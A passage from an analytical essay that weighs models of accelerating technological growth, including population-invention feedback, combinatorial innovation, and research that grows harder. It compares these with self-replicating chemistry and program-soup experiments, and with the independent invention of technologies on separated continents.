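Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low for one century makes growth over the next look too fast, and so makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also thought that McEvedy and Jones had pictured history as big inventions followed by pauses, so any bias in their guesses would count against a smooth curve. These are good reasons to think the acceleration was real, but weaker reasons to think it was smooth. In the same table, the population grows by a quarter between 10,000 and 5000 BC and then nearly triples in the next 2,000 years. When Kremer left out the figures after 1960, he found a statistical break at 1800, around when a jump from industrialization would appear.

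His other test compares separate regions rather than relying on the shape of a curve. The rising seas that isolated Tasmania also cut Australia and the Americas off from the Old World and from each other. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and they did. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came second with about 0.4, then Australia with 0.03, and Tasmania had the simplest tools. If size had nothing to do with technology, four regions would fall into this order one time in 24.

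That is suggestive, but the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate, and Kremer's equation fits the sizes of the gaps poorly. With research productivity set to match the Old World, it gives the Americas about a sixth of their estimated density. That productivity value is also about six times what his long-run data imply. The evidence supports a link between population size and invention much better than any particular value of r.

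### Inventions as ingredients

Growth could also accelerate without more people, if each invention served as an ingredient for others. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the set of things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". The theory of the adjacent possible, or TAP, turns this into an equation. In the form that Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, analyse, it is

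**next M = M × (1 − μ) + α₂ × (number of pairs) + α₃ × (number of trios) + …**

- **M** is the number of different items that exist now, such as tools or techniques.
- **μ** (mu) is the share of items that disappear at each step because people forget or abandon them.
- **α₂** (alpha) is the fraction of all possible pairs that yield something new in one step. A stone point and a wooden shaft make a spear, but most pairs make nothing.
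- **α₃** does the same for combinations of three, and the sum continues up to a combination of everything at once. The fractions usually get smaller, since larger combinations are harder to make work.

The number of combinations grows very fast. Ten items have 1,013 combinations of two or more, eleven have 2,036, and twenty have more than a million. Each new item at least doubles the number of combinations and so at least halves the wait for the next item.

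The curve stays flat for so long because a few items can form only a few combinations. Suppose there are two items and 1% of all combinations succeed per step. With only one combination to try, the expected gain in the first step is a hundredth of an item, and the count barely grows for dozens of steps. By step 85 it has passed ten billion. If only one combination in 10,000 succeeds, the flat part lasts about 7,800 steps, and the explosion afterwards looks much the same.

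Losses can prevent the explosion altogether. Cortês and colleagues calculate that a collection starting with two items and a 1% success rate dies out if the loss rate, μ, is above 0.5%. If μ is lower, losses only postpone the explosion, to step 167 when μ is 0.4%. There are almost no intermediate outcomes, because a collection that grows a little soon gains items much faster than it loses them, while one that shrinks a little has fewer combinations left with which to recover.

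Kauffman (2022), in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems*, says the equation roughly describes the chemical evolution of the universe, the evolution of life and the last 2.5 million years of technology. A graph of technology's growth does show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, but so does a graph of an ordinary exponential if it covers enough time.

The equation is also very flexible. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fit versions of it to several histories, choosing different terms for each. For world population they keep only the term for pairs, reasoning that people reproduce in pairs. This gives the same hyperbola as Kremer's explanation based on inventors and von Foerster's based on cooperators. The mechanism is hard to believe, since the number of births depends on the number of actual couples, not possible ones.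 If three such different explanations lead to the same curve, we can't use the curve to tell which of them is right.

They also fit a list of 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, which appear to come faster and faster until 2029. Such a list is weak evidence of acceleration, because its compiler knows far more about the last few centuries than about the previous billion years, and so will find more recent events that seem important.

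Patents are a better test, since the patent office counts them as they arrive. Bellina and colleagues report that the number of US patents has grown exponentially since the nineteenth century, with no sign of hyperbolic growth. They treat each patent as a combination of its assigned technology codes. The number of codes grew only linearly until about 1980, so new patents seldom added a new kind of component. A combinatorial explosion requires inventions to become components of later ones, and most may be too specialized for that.

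Steady growth isn't strong evidence against an explosion either. Cortês and colleagues describe a variant in which people mostly improve single items and only rarely combine them. The number of items then grows almost perfectly exponentially, with no sign of the coming change, until combinations take over. Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, adds a resource that invention uses up. Innovation then takes off, rises and falls in cycles, or collapses, depending only on how quickly the resource grows back. Wong and Bartlett have proposed that whole civilizations could collapse too. A model that can produce all these histories can't predict which one will occur unless its parameters are measured independently.

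### Research that gets harder

Neither Kremer's simplest model nor the TAP equation allows for the possibility that people make the easy discoveries first. The economist Charles Jones added this in 1995. In his model,

**rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)**

- **L** is the amount of research labour, and **δ** (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they work on the same problems and get in each other's way.
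- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, each researcher's percentage contribution stays the same as technology advances. At 1, it halves whenever technology doubles, and at 3 it falls to an eighth.

With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 makes technology's percentage growth fade toward zero. Growth can hold steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising, and in the long run it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of that number. For example, if λ is 1, β is 2 and the number of researchers rises by 1% a year, technology eventually improves by 0.5% a year.

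The result changes if technology supplies its own researchers. Suppose research labour grows in proportion to A, as it would if programs did the research on a fixed stock of computers and A measured the programs' efficiency. Replacing L with a multiple of A turns Jones's equation into the one at the start of this section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is then faster than exponential exactly when λ is greater than β. Doubling the technology doubles the workforce, and the growth rate rises if the extra workers speed up research by more than the increased difficulty slows it.

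The condition for acceleration was easier to meet in farming societies. In Kremer's model, if landowners receive about a third of output, the population that the land can feed rises with the cube of technology. Research labour then grows much faster than technology, and growth accelerates as long as 3λ is greater than β. This may be why the old loop could accelerate even if ideas were quite quickly getting harder to find.

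Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much harder research has become in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, progress per unit of research effort halved about every 13 years.

These figures give rough values for the ratio of β to λ, which must be below 1 for the loop to accelerate. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace doubled about 4 times, so the ratio is about 0.2. A loop in which research labour doubled with every doubling of chip density would speed up. For the economy as a whole, productivity takes about 40 years to double, and research gets half as effective about three times in that period, so the ratio is about 3. A loop in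 which research labour doubled with every doubling of general productivity would slow down. Forecasters' estimates for AI research itself matter more to the narrow claim, but they are very uncertain.

Kremer had found a much more favourable result for the whole economy. Combining the long-run population data with modern growth rates, he got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, for a β/λ ratio of 0.5. Most of the difference comes from who counts as a researcher. Kremer counted everybody, and the population grew by about 1% a year. Bloom and colleagues counted research effort, which grew several times faster and should have sped up progress if ideas had been as easy to find as before. Their measure is better for recent decades, but it can't be extended to the Bronze Age, when nobody was a full-time researcher and the people improving tools were mostly the people using them.

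Whether A appears to accelerate also depends on how it is measured. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. A rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress looks exponential if measured by the odds. Deciding whether technology in general is accelerating requires a definition of doubling, and there is no agreed one.

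### How short can one round get?

Real improvements arrive in rounds. Somebody has to build a better lathe, for example, before using it to cut a better screw. All but one of the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for Forethought in 2026, worked out what difference the rounds make.

A process that improves in rounds can reach infinity at a finite date only if its gains add up without limit and the lengths of its rounds add up to a finite total. If every round takes a year, there are only ten rounds in ten years, and ten finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large they are. But if the rounds get shorter fast enough, even the same small gain in each round will add up to infinity by a finite date.

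Rounds shorten "fast enough" if their total time stays below some fixed limit, however many rounds there are. Rounds that keep halving in length meet this condition, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as long, the total grows without limit, though very slowly.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a feedback loop that accelerates. In his example, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then programs running on those computers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. On this pattern, speed becomes infinite four years after the programs take over.

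Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

| Doubling | Without a minimum: length | Finished at year | With a three-month minimum: length | Finished at year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 |
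| 5th | 6 weeks | 3.88 | 3 months | 4 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 3 months | 5.25 |

The two columns are identical for almost four years. After that, the version with a minimum settles into exponential growth, doubling four times a year. This is a 16-fold increase each year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start. Growth can therefore become much faster even if it can't become infinite. Ord expects AI research to follow something like this pattern, accelerating for a period, then settling into a faster exponential, and later levelling off as the systems approach some limit.

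Solomonoff's series also assumes that each doubling is as easy as the last, which wasn't true of chips. With the ratio of 0.2 from above and no duplicated effort, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and the series ends after about 4.7 years instead of 4. With a ratio above 1, each doubling would take longer than the last and the series would never end. Increasing difficulty can delay the explosion slightly or prevent it, depending on this ratio, which researchers can measure only roughly.

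The 1960 population formula would have failed even if parents had gone on wanting large families, because human generations have a minimum length. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula had the population doubling every six months by the end of 2025, but a pregnancy takes nine months. For most of history, the loop between people and technology was also slowed by the time children took to grow up and learn what their parents knew, which no invention could shorten by much. Machines that do research might remove that delay, but others would remain, such as the time needed to build factories and run experiments.

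It can be very hard for a civilization inside such a loop to tell whether its progress is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose two civilizations have research labour that grows in step with their technology, but r is 1.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. After one doubling of technology, the next takes 7% less time in the first and 7% more in the second, a difference that a war or a few good harvests could hide. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold advance, the first is doubling its technology twice as fast as at the start, and the second is doubling its technology half as fast. Their historians might need an advance that large to tell which kind of civilization they live in. Both civilizations have technology that improves technology, so this feedback permits acceleration but doesn't guarantee it.

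## Is self-replicating chemistry a good analogy?

People who expect technology to take off often compare it with the origin of life. Before life, reactions on the young Earth made and destroyed molecules, but a molecule that lasted unusually long couldn't pass that quality on. Then a replicator appeared. A replicator is anything that causes more copies of itself to exist and whose copying errors can themselves be copied. Better copiers became more common, and some errors in their copies produced better ones still. On this analogy, cumulative culture was a second such transition, with techniques in place of molecules, so a species' technology should be as unlikely to stop developing as replicators in a pond are to stop evolving.

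If the comparison holds, it gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Copying, error and selection don't depend on anything peculiar to humans.

### Search and mass

Yudkowsky made the case most fully in "The First World Takeover", a post in his debate with Hanson. He writes that for nine billion years after the Big Bang, how common something was depended only on how often it formed by accident and how long it lasted. A long-lived star didn't make the next star more likely to last. He supposes that the first replicator had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming. By making ten billion copies, it would have made its pattern ten billion times more common. Yudkowsky thinks the errors in the copies mattered far more than their number. A few of the faulty copies were better at copying than the original, so replicators were trying out variations on something that already worked. He describes this as the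 first search in the universe.

He argues that the search matters more than the mass taking part in it. Suppose someone replaced several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of life would drop, but evolution would jump ahead billions of years, and the cells would soon multiply to make up the loss. By the same reasoning, the size of a civilization's industry might be a worse predictor of its future than its ability to find improvements.

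Hanson said he disagreed with nothing important in this history, but he disagreed about what to compare with the creation of machine minds. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he points out that every comparison ignores some details, and that which ones to ignore depends on the question. For example, a hammer's weight matters to someone carrying it in a toolkit, and its colour to someone hanging it on a wall. For machine minds he preferred concepts from the economics of growth, which group their creation with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

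Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) replies that choosing this group almost settles the argument in advance. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Only knowledge of the mechanism helps with something that has never happened before. Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the growth concepts on other systems.

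Yudkowsky's objection also counts against his own grouping, since "optimization" covers bacteria, brains and AI about as loosely as "sudden speed-up" covers farms and factories. But he compared the origin of life with self-improving AI only to indicate how large an event he had in mind, and he denied that anyone could extrapolate from one to the other. Support for the analogy therefore has to come from the mechanism, which means asking whether chemistry tends toward replication and whether technology tends toward self-improvement for the same reasons.

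### Does chemistry lean toward replication?

The chemist Addy Pross starts from the observation that a population can last even if its members don't. A rock persists because very little happens to it, whereas a colony of bacteria persists because new cells replace the ones that die. Pross calls this second way of lasting dynamic kinetic stability. In its simplest form,

**change in population = (copying rate − decay rate) × population**

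If molecules copy themselves faster than they decay, their population grows until materials run short, then holds steady as individual molecules form and decay. A variant that copies faster or decays more slowly displaces the rest. Pross proposes that replicators therefore tend toward greater persistence, much as ordinary chemicals tend toward states of lower energy.

The arithmetic is sound, but the general law of chemistry based on it is only a proposal. It also applies only once a replicator exists, and what persists best may be very simple. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman's laboratory put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly transferred a little of the mixture to a fresh tube. This selected for the RNA that copied fastest. Shorter molecules take less time to copy, and by the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83% of its length, including almost everything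 the virus needed outside the tube.

Chemistry might also start to reproduce without any single molecule that copies itself. An autocatalytic set is a group of molecules that together speed up the reactions producing all of them. For example, A and B might both form from simple "food" molecules in the surroundings, with A speeding up the production of B and B the production of A. Stuart Kauffman, who also devised the theory of the adjacent possible, argued in 1986 that such sets become almost certain once there are enough kinds of molecule. As molecules get longer, the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of molecules, so even if each molecule has only a tiny chance of speeding up any given reaction, enough reactions are eventually sped up to form an autocatalytic set.

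Critics noticed that this requires a lot of catalysis. If each molecule has a fixed chance of speeding up each reaction, the number of reactions a typical molecule speeds up grows exponentially with the length of the longest molecules. Real molecules are unlikely to be so versatile. Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel studied how much catalysis was necessary, using a model in which molecules are strings, built from two kinds of unit, that can join or split. Steel and the mathematician Elchanan Mossel proved in 2005 that the number of reactions each molecule speeds up needs to grow only in proportion to the maximum length. In Hordijk and Steel's simulations, an average of one to two reactions per molecule was enough for strings of moderate length.

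This is a theorem about a model that assigns catalysts to reactions at random and ignores side reactions and shortages. Experiments show that small sets can exist. In 2012 Niles Lehman's laboratory made RNA fragments that helped one another assemble, and a cooperating network of three grew faster than fragments that helped only themselves. But the fragments came from a naturally occurring ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up reactions. It is also uncertain how far such sets can evolve. Vera Vasas and colleagues found in 2010 that one much-studied kind of simulated set passed on its composition too inaccurately for selection to improve it. Such a set would spread without searching, so it would lack the half of the process that Yudkowsky considers important.

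The physicist Jeremy England asked whether the flow of energy pushes matter toward life. In 2013 he derived a minimum for the heat a self-copying system must release. Copying that rarely runs backwards must give off heat, for the same reason that a dropped egg doesn't reassemble itself. England later proposed what he calls dissipative adaptation. When an outside source such as sunlight keeps driving matter, some rearrangements absorb energy and then release it as heat, which makes them hard to undo. Over time, the matter should end up in arrangements that were good at absorbing energy from that source.

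The minimum is a theorem, but the wider idea is still a proposal, supported mainly by simulations of simple systems. A minimum requirement doesn't make something more likely to happen, just as a car needs a certain amount of fuel to cross a desert, but filling the tank doesn't make the driver more likely to go there. The biophysicist Eugene Shakhnovich called England's ideas "extremely speculative" as applied to life, and Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes later showed in simple models that releasing more energy doesn't always make lifelike processes work better. Even if England is right, many nonliving things, such as whirlpools, also form by using up a flow of energy, and they don't copy errors, so they don't search either.

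### How close are chemists to a replicator?

Modern cells need proteins to copy their DNA and DNA to make their proteins, so it is hard to see how either could have come first. RNA may solve this problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Did Life Begin in an RNA World?* (2026), because it can store information as DNA does and speed up reactions as proteins do. An RNA molecule that speeds up reactions is called a ribozyme, and one that copied RNA, including its own sequence, could start evolution with a single kind of molecule.

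Nobody has yet made a ribozyme that can copy itself. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, a review of the field, describes steady progress. In 2001 the best copying ribozyme could add 14 letters to an RNA strand. By 2013 one could add over 200, more than its own length, but it couldn't copy its own sequence. These ribozymes were so large that they were unlikely to arise by chance, and they folded so tightly that they were hard to copy.

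In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) looked for something shorter. They began with about 12 trillion random RNA sequences and repeatedly kept the ones that could join pieces of RNA in the order set by a template. After 18 rounds they had QT45, a ribozyme only 45 letters long. RNA copying has two steps, like making a photograph from a negative. QT45 can make its own negative, called the complementary strand, and in a separate reaction it can use that strand to make another QT45. Each step took 72 days in slightly alkaline ice at −7 °C, with a yield of about 0.2%. For the second step, the researchers had to supply the correct three-letter pieces and one correct six-letter piece.

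Several things still prevent a full cycle. QT45 has to fold to work, but must unfold to serve as a template. The complementary strands also tend to stick together, which disables both. And copying is much too slow to replace the molecules that break down. Under standard conditions, half of them break down in about 117 days, and at that rate about a third would be gone after 72 days. A population of QT45 left to itself would disappear, so it fails Pross's condition for persistence.

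Accuracy is another problem. With random three-letter pieces, QT45 gets 94.1% of the letters in its complementary strand right, an average of 2.7 mistakes in 45 letters. Gianni and colleagues calculate that at this accuracy fewer than 0.5% of the molecules in an evolving population would still work. At 97.4%, which a larger ribozyme has achieved, about 12% would. Evolution needs some errors, but if there are too many, improvements are lost from one generation to the next.

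Chemists have solved some of these problems separately. In 2025 James Attwater, Philipp Holliger and colleagues used cycles of freezing, thawing and changing acidity to pull strands apart, and a larger ribozyme then copied short stretches of RNA exponentially, including a fragment of itself. Space Daily's *Chemists have demonstrated for the first time how RNA may have copied* (2026) reports that this was the first time a ribozyme had done so under conditions plausible for the early Earth. Ribozymes have now made full-length copies of themselves from three-letter pieces, but none has done so from single letters, according to Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* (2026). Another review, *Brave new RNA world(s)*, welcomes QT45 but acknowledges that such systems may be far from open-ended evolution.

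QT45 makes the first replicator seem less improbable. Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 10¹⁶ would fold the same way, and 10¹⁶ strands of this length weigh only about a quarter of a milligram. Their starting pool was much smaller and had roughly a one in a thousand chance of containing this fold, yet they found it, along with two unrelated short ribozymes that could also copy RNA. Unless they were very lucky, many different sequences must be able to do so.

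But the early Earth would have had to supply strands of that length. *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome* argues that even strands of 40 to 50 letters may be too long to form spontaneously, and that the first ribozyme may instead have made RNA's building blocks. If so, the chance of a replicator depends heavily on the local chemistry, and experiments that start with a tube of random RNA can't measure that chance.

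### Replicators in a soup of programs

Computers let researchers rerun an origin of self-replication thousands of times. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions in the programming language they used. Some instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so a running program can overwrite itself or its neighbour.

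In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end and ran the result as one 128-byte program. It then cut the pair apart and returned both halves to the soup. The experimenters also changed a small fraction of bytes at random. They set no goal and gave no reward for copying.

At first little seems to happen. Then, in some runs, a program appears that copies itself over whatever it meets, and its copies do the same. The researchers detected this by running ordinary file-compression software on the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller size than random bytes. In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over within 16,000 epochs. They took over about as often when the researchers switched off the random changes, so the programs' effects on one another were enough to produce replicators.

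A single replicator can fail to take over. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one hand-written replicator into a soup of random programs, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. Half the time the replicator is the second program in its pair, so the first one runs and may destroy it. After the first few copies, the replicator is much less likely to die out. If any program can meet any other, about 17 doublings are enough to fill the soup. On a flat grid where only neighbours meet, replicators spread outward, and the time they need grows with the width of the grid.

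The result also depends on the language. In a version of Forth, an older programming language, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. On a simulated Z80, a real computer chip, several generations of replicators displaced one another. But in SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise, even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes. They designed a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator, but none appeared there either. When they put a finished replicator into either soup, it often took over quickly.

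SUBLEQ can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so general computing power doesn't ensure that replicators will appear, or even that they are possible. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a simple artificial world that can run any computation, and proves that nothing in it can replicate in a non-trivial way. The world's computing units stop working when they meet or enter each other's territory, so they can't pass information to one another. The cultural counterpart would be a species whose members could each solve any problem but couldn't learn from one another.

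### Finding a replicator and spreading one

The 2024 paper concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. A July 2026 follow-up by some of the same authors revises that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had developed a test that recognizes a single replicator directly, so they no longer had to wait for replicators to take over the soup and could compare it with a process that just generates programs at random.

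| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs running on one another in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

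Interaction found a replicator about six times faster than completely random bytes did, but a good mixture of random bytes was about 50 times faster than interaction. The byte 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so this value makes it easier to copy a program exactly over its neighbour.

The comparison favours random sampling in one respect, since the researchers chose the best mixtures of bytes knowing what a replicator in this language needs. Random sampling also replaces every byte each time. When they changed only one byte in a hundred, which is closer to what happens in the soup, finding a replicator took 440 million programs with uniform random bytes, far more than with interaction, but only about a million with the best mixture. So the mixture of bytes mattered more than whether the programs interacted.

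Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators have to build up from smaller parts. They defined a "merger" as a program copying a run of bytes that had never been copied together before, and cancelled any interaction that would have stacked too many mergers on top of one another. Replicators still appeared, a little later than usual, but they couldn't take over the soup. Random sampling can't produce a takeover either, because it treats every program separately, so a replicator has nothing to overwrite.

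Five million programs is about 38 epochs in a soup of the original size, but many of the original soups had no takeover after 16,000 epochs. The two papers mainly used different versions of the language, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that many replicators arise and die out before one succeeds.

Only the spread of replicators behaves like an attractor. Once a replicator appears, soups with completely different starting bytes fill with copies and usually stay that way. The first appearance is more a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the programming language and the mixture of ingredients. This supports the idea that a working loop of technological self-improvement would be hard to stop once it had spread widely. It gives much less support to the idea that most civilizations will find such a loop, because their odds might differ as much as those of Forth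 and SUBLEQ. For example, a species that lives underwater and can't use fire might be intelligent enough and still have very low odds.

### What gets copied, and what selects it?

A replicator can rely on something else to copy it, as a virus relies on a cell, so a hammer isn't ruled out just because people have to make the copies. A technique counts as a replicator if using it leads other people to adopt it, and if their mistakes and changes can also spread. Many techniques meet this standard.

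Self-replicating chemistry and culture are also closely alike in how copying fails. In both, information can be lost even while copying continues. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that longer genetic sequences need more accurate copying, and that once a sequence exceeds some length, errors destroy information faster than selection can restore it. In Henrich's model of culture, a skill decays if it is too hard for the number of people available to learn it.

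The parallel is weaker for selection. Selection among molecules favours whatever copies quickly and lasts, as Spiegelman's shrinking virus showed, while selection among techniques favours whatever people keep using and passing on. Cigarettes have spread to almost every country although they don't help people invent things, and a better way of keeping laboratory records may never leave one university. Copying with selection tends to make technology better at spreading. Self-improving technology must also speed up improvement, and selection favours techniques that do this only if they do better than their rivals and the benefit arrives soon enough for people to notice.

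Competition can push civilizations toward self-improving technology. A state that has its metalworkers improve their own tools may win more wars, which gives its neighbours a reason to imitate it. But without neighbours to compete with, an empire might reward poetry, obedience or elaborate tombs for centuries, and its techniques would keep evolving in those directions.

Technology also has designers, who can reject a bad idea without trying it and borrow a good one from an unrelated machine, so the search for better designs is much faster in technology than in chemistry. The program soups leave out most of this advantage. Knierim and colleagues don't consider the interactions in them a good model of how living things recombine their genes, and they call finding a better model an open problem. If technology grows mainly by combining existing inventions, we can learn little from the soups about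 how it improves.

Designers can also slow the search down. People sometimes foresee where a line of research is leading and decide not to pursue it, which replicating molecules don't do. They can keep a method secret or forbid it. Foresight therefore makes the process faster but less certain, and we can't learn from the chemical analogy which effect is larger.

### Has every such process met a limit?

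*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against runaway improvement on the grounds that the Earth still exists in roughly its present form, so no self-reinforcing process in its history can have got completely out of control. Teachers train better teachers, and better chips run the software for designing chips, but neither process has exploded. Invasive species spread rapidly until they fill the available territory. According to the essay, AI might be the first exception, but we shouldn't assume that it will be.

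The objection correctly rules out infinite growth, but it is much less informative about how far a process can go before it stops. Life, a self-reinforcing process, helped give the Earth its present form. The early atmosphere had almost no free oxygen, and today's is about 21% oxygen because photosynthesizing microbes multiplied across the oceans. Life's growth did reach a limit, but only after it had transformed the planet's surface.

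Growth in quantity can also end long before improvement does. About a hundred doublings separate a single bacterium from all the living matter on Earth today. Life growing unchecked could have reached that amount within a century at even one doubling a year, so materials and energy must have limited its quantity for most of its history. Yet during that time life evolved eyes, nerves and brains. This fits Yudkowsky's point that the search matters more than the mass, although the later search was often extremely slow.

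A stronger version of the objection is that limits usually come from outside the loop, as they probably did for Hanson's bursts of mutually improving tools. Teaching can improve only as far as human minds allow, and chip design has to wait for manufacturing. A loop gets past such a limit only if it can also improve whatever is holding it back. AI research may be able to do this with the human share of the work, but other limits would remain. Earlier loops stopped, which is a good reason to expect this one to stop eventually, but we can't tell from them whether it will stop after a twofold improvement or a billionfold one.

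### What can one origin show?

As far as anyone knows, all life on Earth descends from a single population. Replicators may have arisen only once, or they may have arisen many times, with one lineage eating or outcompeting the rest. Hanson notes that our form of life seems to have removed every trace of any other, and the program soups behave in much the same way. Both histories would leave the same evidence, so we can't infer from common ancestry whether life was a rare accident or nearly inevitable.

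Observer selection makes this worse, since everyone who asks about the first replicator lives on a planet that had one. Yudkowsky's inference from the apparent emptiness of the sky that the first replicator must have been very improbable is also weak, because the sky would look equally empty if microbes were common and intelligent species were rare.

The origin of life therefore shows that a self-reinforcing search can begin without a designer and go on for billions of years, but not how often one begins. The evidence on frequency is better for technology, because human societies in different parts of the world developed for thousands of years with little or no contact.

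## Did separate human societies arrive at the same technologies?

Rising seas cut the Americas off from Eurasia more than 10,000 years ago. People on the two sides then had almost no contact until 1492, and both kept inventing things. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that only a rerun of history could prove that inventions are inevitable. But continents that developed separately are a partial substitute. If isolated populations developed the same techniques in the same order, local accidents probably had little influence on the sequence.

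Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think separate societies did arrive at roughly the same technologies. *The future of AI is already written* argues that people discover technologies and don't really choose them. Each invention needs earlier ones, as a telescope needs ground lenses, so inventions form a tree whose shape nobody designed. Their main example is that when the Spanish met the Aztecs in 1519, both peoples had irrigation and terraced fields, street grids around public plazas, the number zero, dyed cotton cloth, currency, stone monuments, hereditary nobles and professional armies. They add that distant civilizations independently developed metallurgy, the wheel, writing and bureaucratic states. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the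 same order" whatever people decide.

Some of these parallels are weaker than they look. Spain got its zero from India by way of Arab mathematicians, so the comparison is between Mexico and all of Eurasia. The clearest American evidence for zero comes from the Maya, not the Aztecs. Most Aztec soldiers were commoners who served for a campaign and then went home. The list also leaves out differences, such as iron, ploughs, gunpowder, ocean-going ships and wheeled vehicles, all of which the Spanish had and the Aztecs lacked.

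### The missing wheelbarrow

The wheel is the main example in *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines but, as far as anyone knows, never on carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of large domestic animals to pull them. Drago answers that handcarts and wheelbarrows need no animals. The Incas had llamas, which can pull a cart, but they loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He concludes that either civilizations can choose which technologies to pursue, or they don't always invent the best one for the job.

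Ancient Mexicans made wheeled figurines, although archaeologists aren't sure that they were toys. Europe's history suggests that the Mexicans overlooked the wheelbarrow rather than rejected it, because Europeans had carts for more than 4,000 years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages. So people can go a very long time without making a simple and useful device, even when they are all familiar with wheels. Wheeled vehicles also spread across Eurasia within a few centuries of their first appearance, around 3500 BCE, and may have had a single origin, so they are a poor example of independent invention.

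Drago's other main example is a Greek geared calculator from about the second century BCE, which tracked the movements of the sun and moon. He says that nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. This is broadly right, though Byzantine and Islamic craftsmen kept making simpler geared calendars in between. European clockmakers eventually reached the same level, so the loss only delayed the technology. But the Greeks' precision gearing led to very little for well over a thousand years, which is some evidence against the view that each invention quickly leads to the next.

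His most serious charge is that nobody could prove the Mechanize thesis wrong. A defender can explain any missing invention by saying that the society needed more time. If the invention later arrives from abroad, that doesn't help, because spreading isn't inventing. Barnett and colleagues also allow that people can do without a technology that has good substitutes, and insist only that they can't forgo one with a large and immediate advantage. Drago replies that one can then say of anything people failed to develop that its advantage can't have been decisive. (Whether people can refuse a dangerous technology is a separate question.)

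The charge is fair to the essay as written, but the thesis can be repaired. Its defenders would have to say in advance what an invention requires and how soon it should follow. GPT-4, a large language model, followed quickly. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train it became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, took much longer. According to an essay by Brian Potter quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily, the science and technology behind it had been in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Inventions therefore don't reliably follow within a few years of becoming possible. A version of the thesis that allows centuries fits these cases better, but the wheelbarrow is evidence against even that version.

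### Farming, states, writing and metal

Comparing four major steps (farming, states, writing and smelting) is a fairer test than listing resemblances. *Let's go fishing* dates the first domestic cereals to between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago, and *Unravelling domestication* (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025) puts domestic millet in northern China by 6,500 years ago. In the Americas, *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication* dates squash to about 10,000 years ago, and *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* dates maize to about 9,000. *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* (Sandeford, 2018) examined ten "primary" states, which arose locally without an older state to imitate. The dates for writing and smelting are common archaeological estimates, and new finds may push them back.

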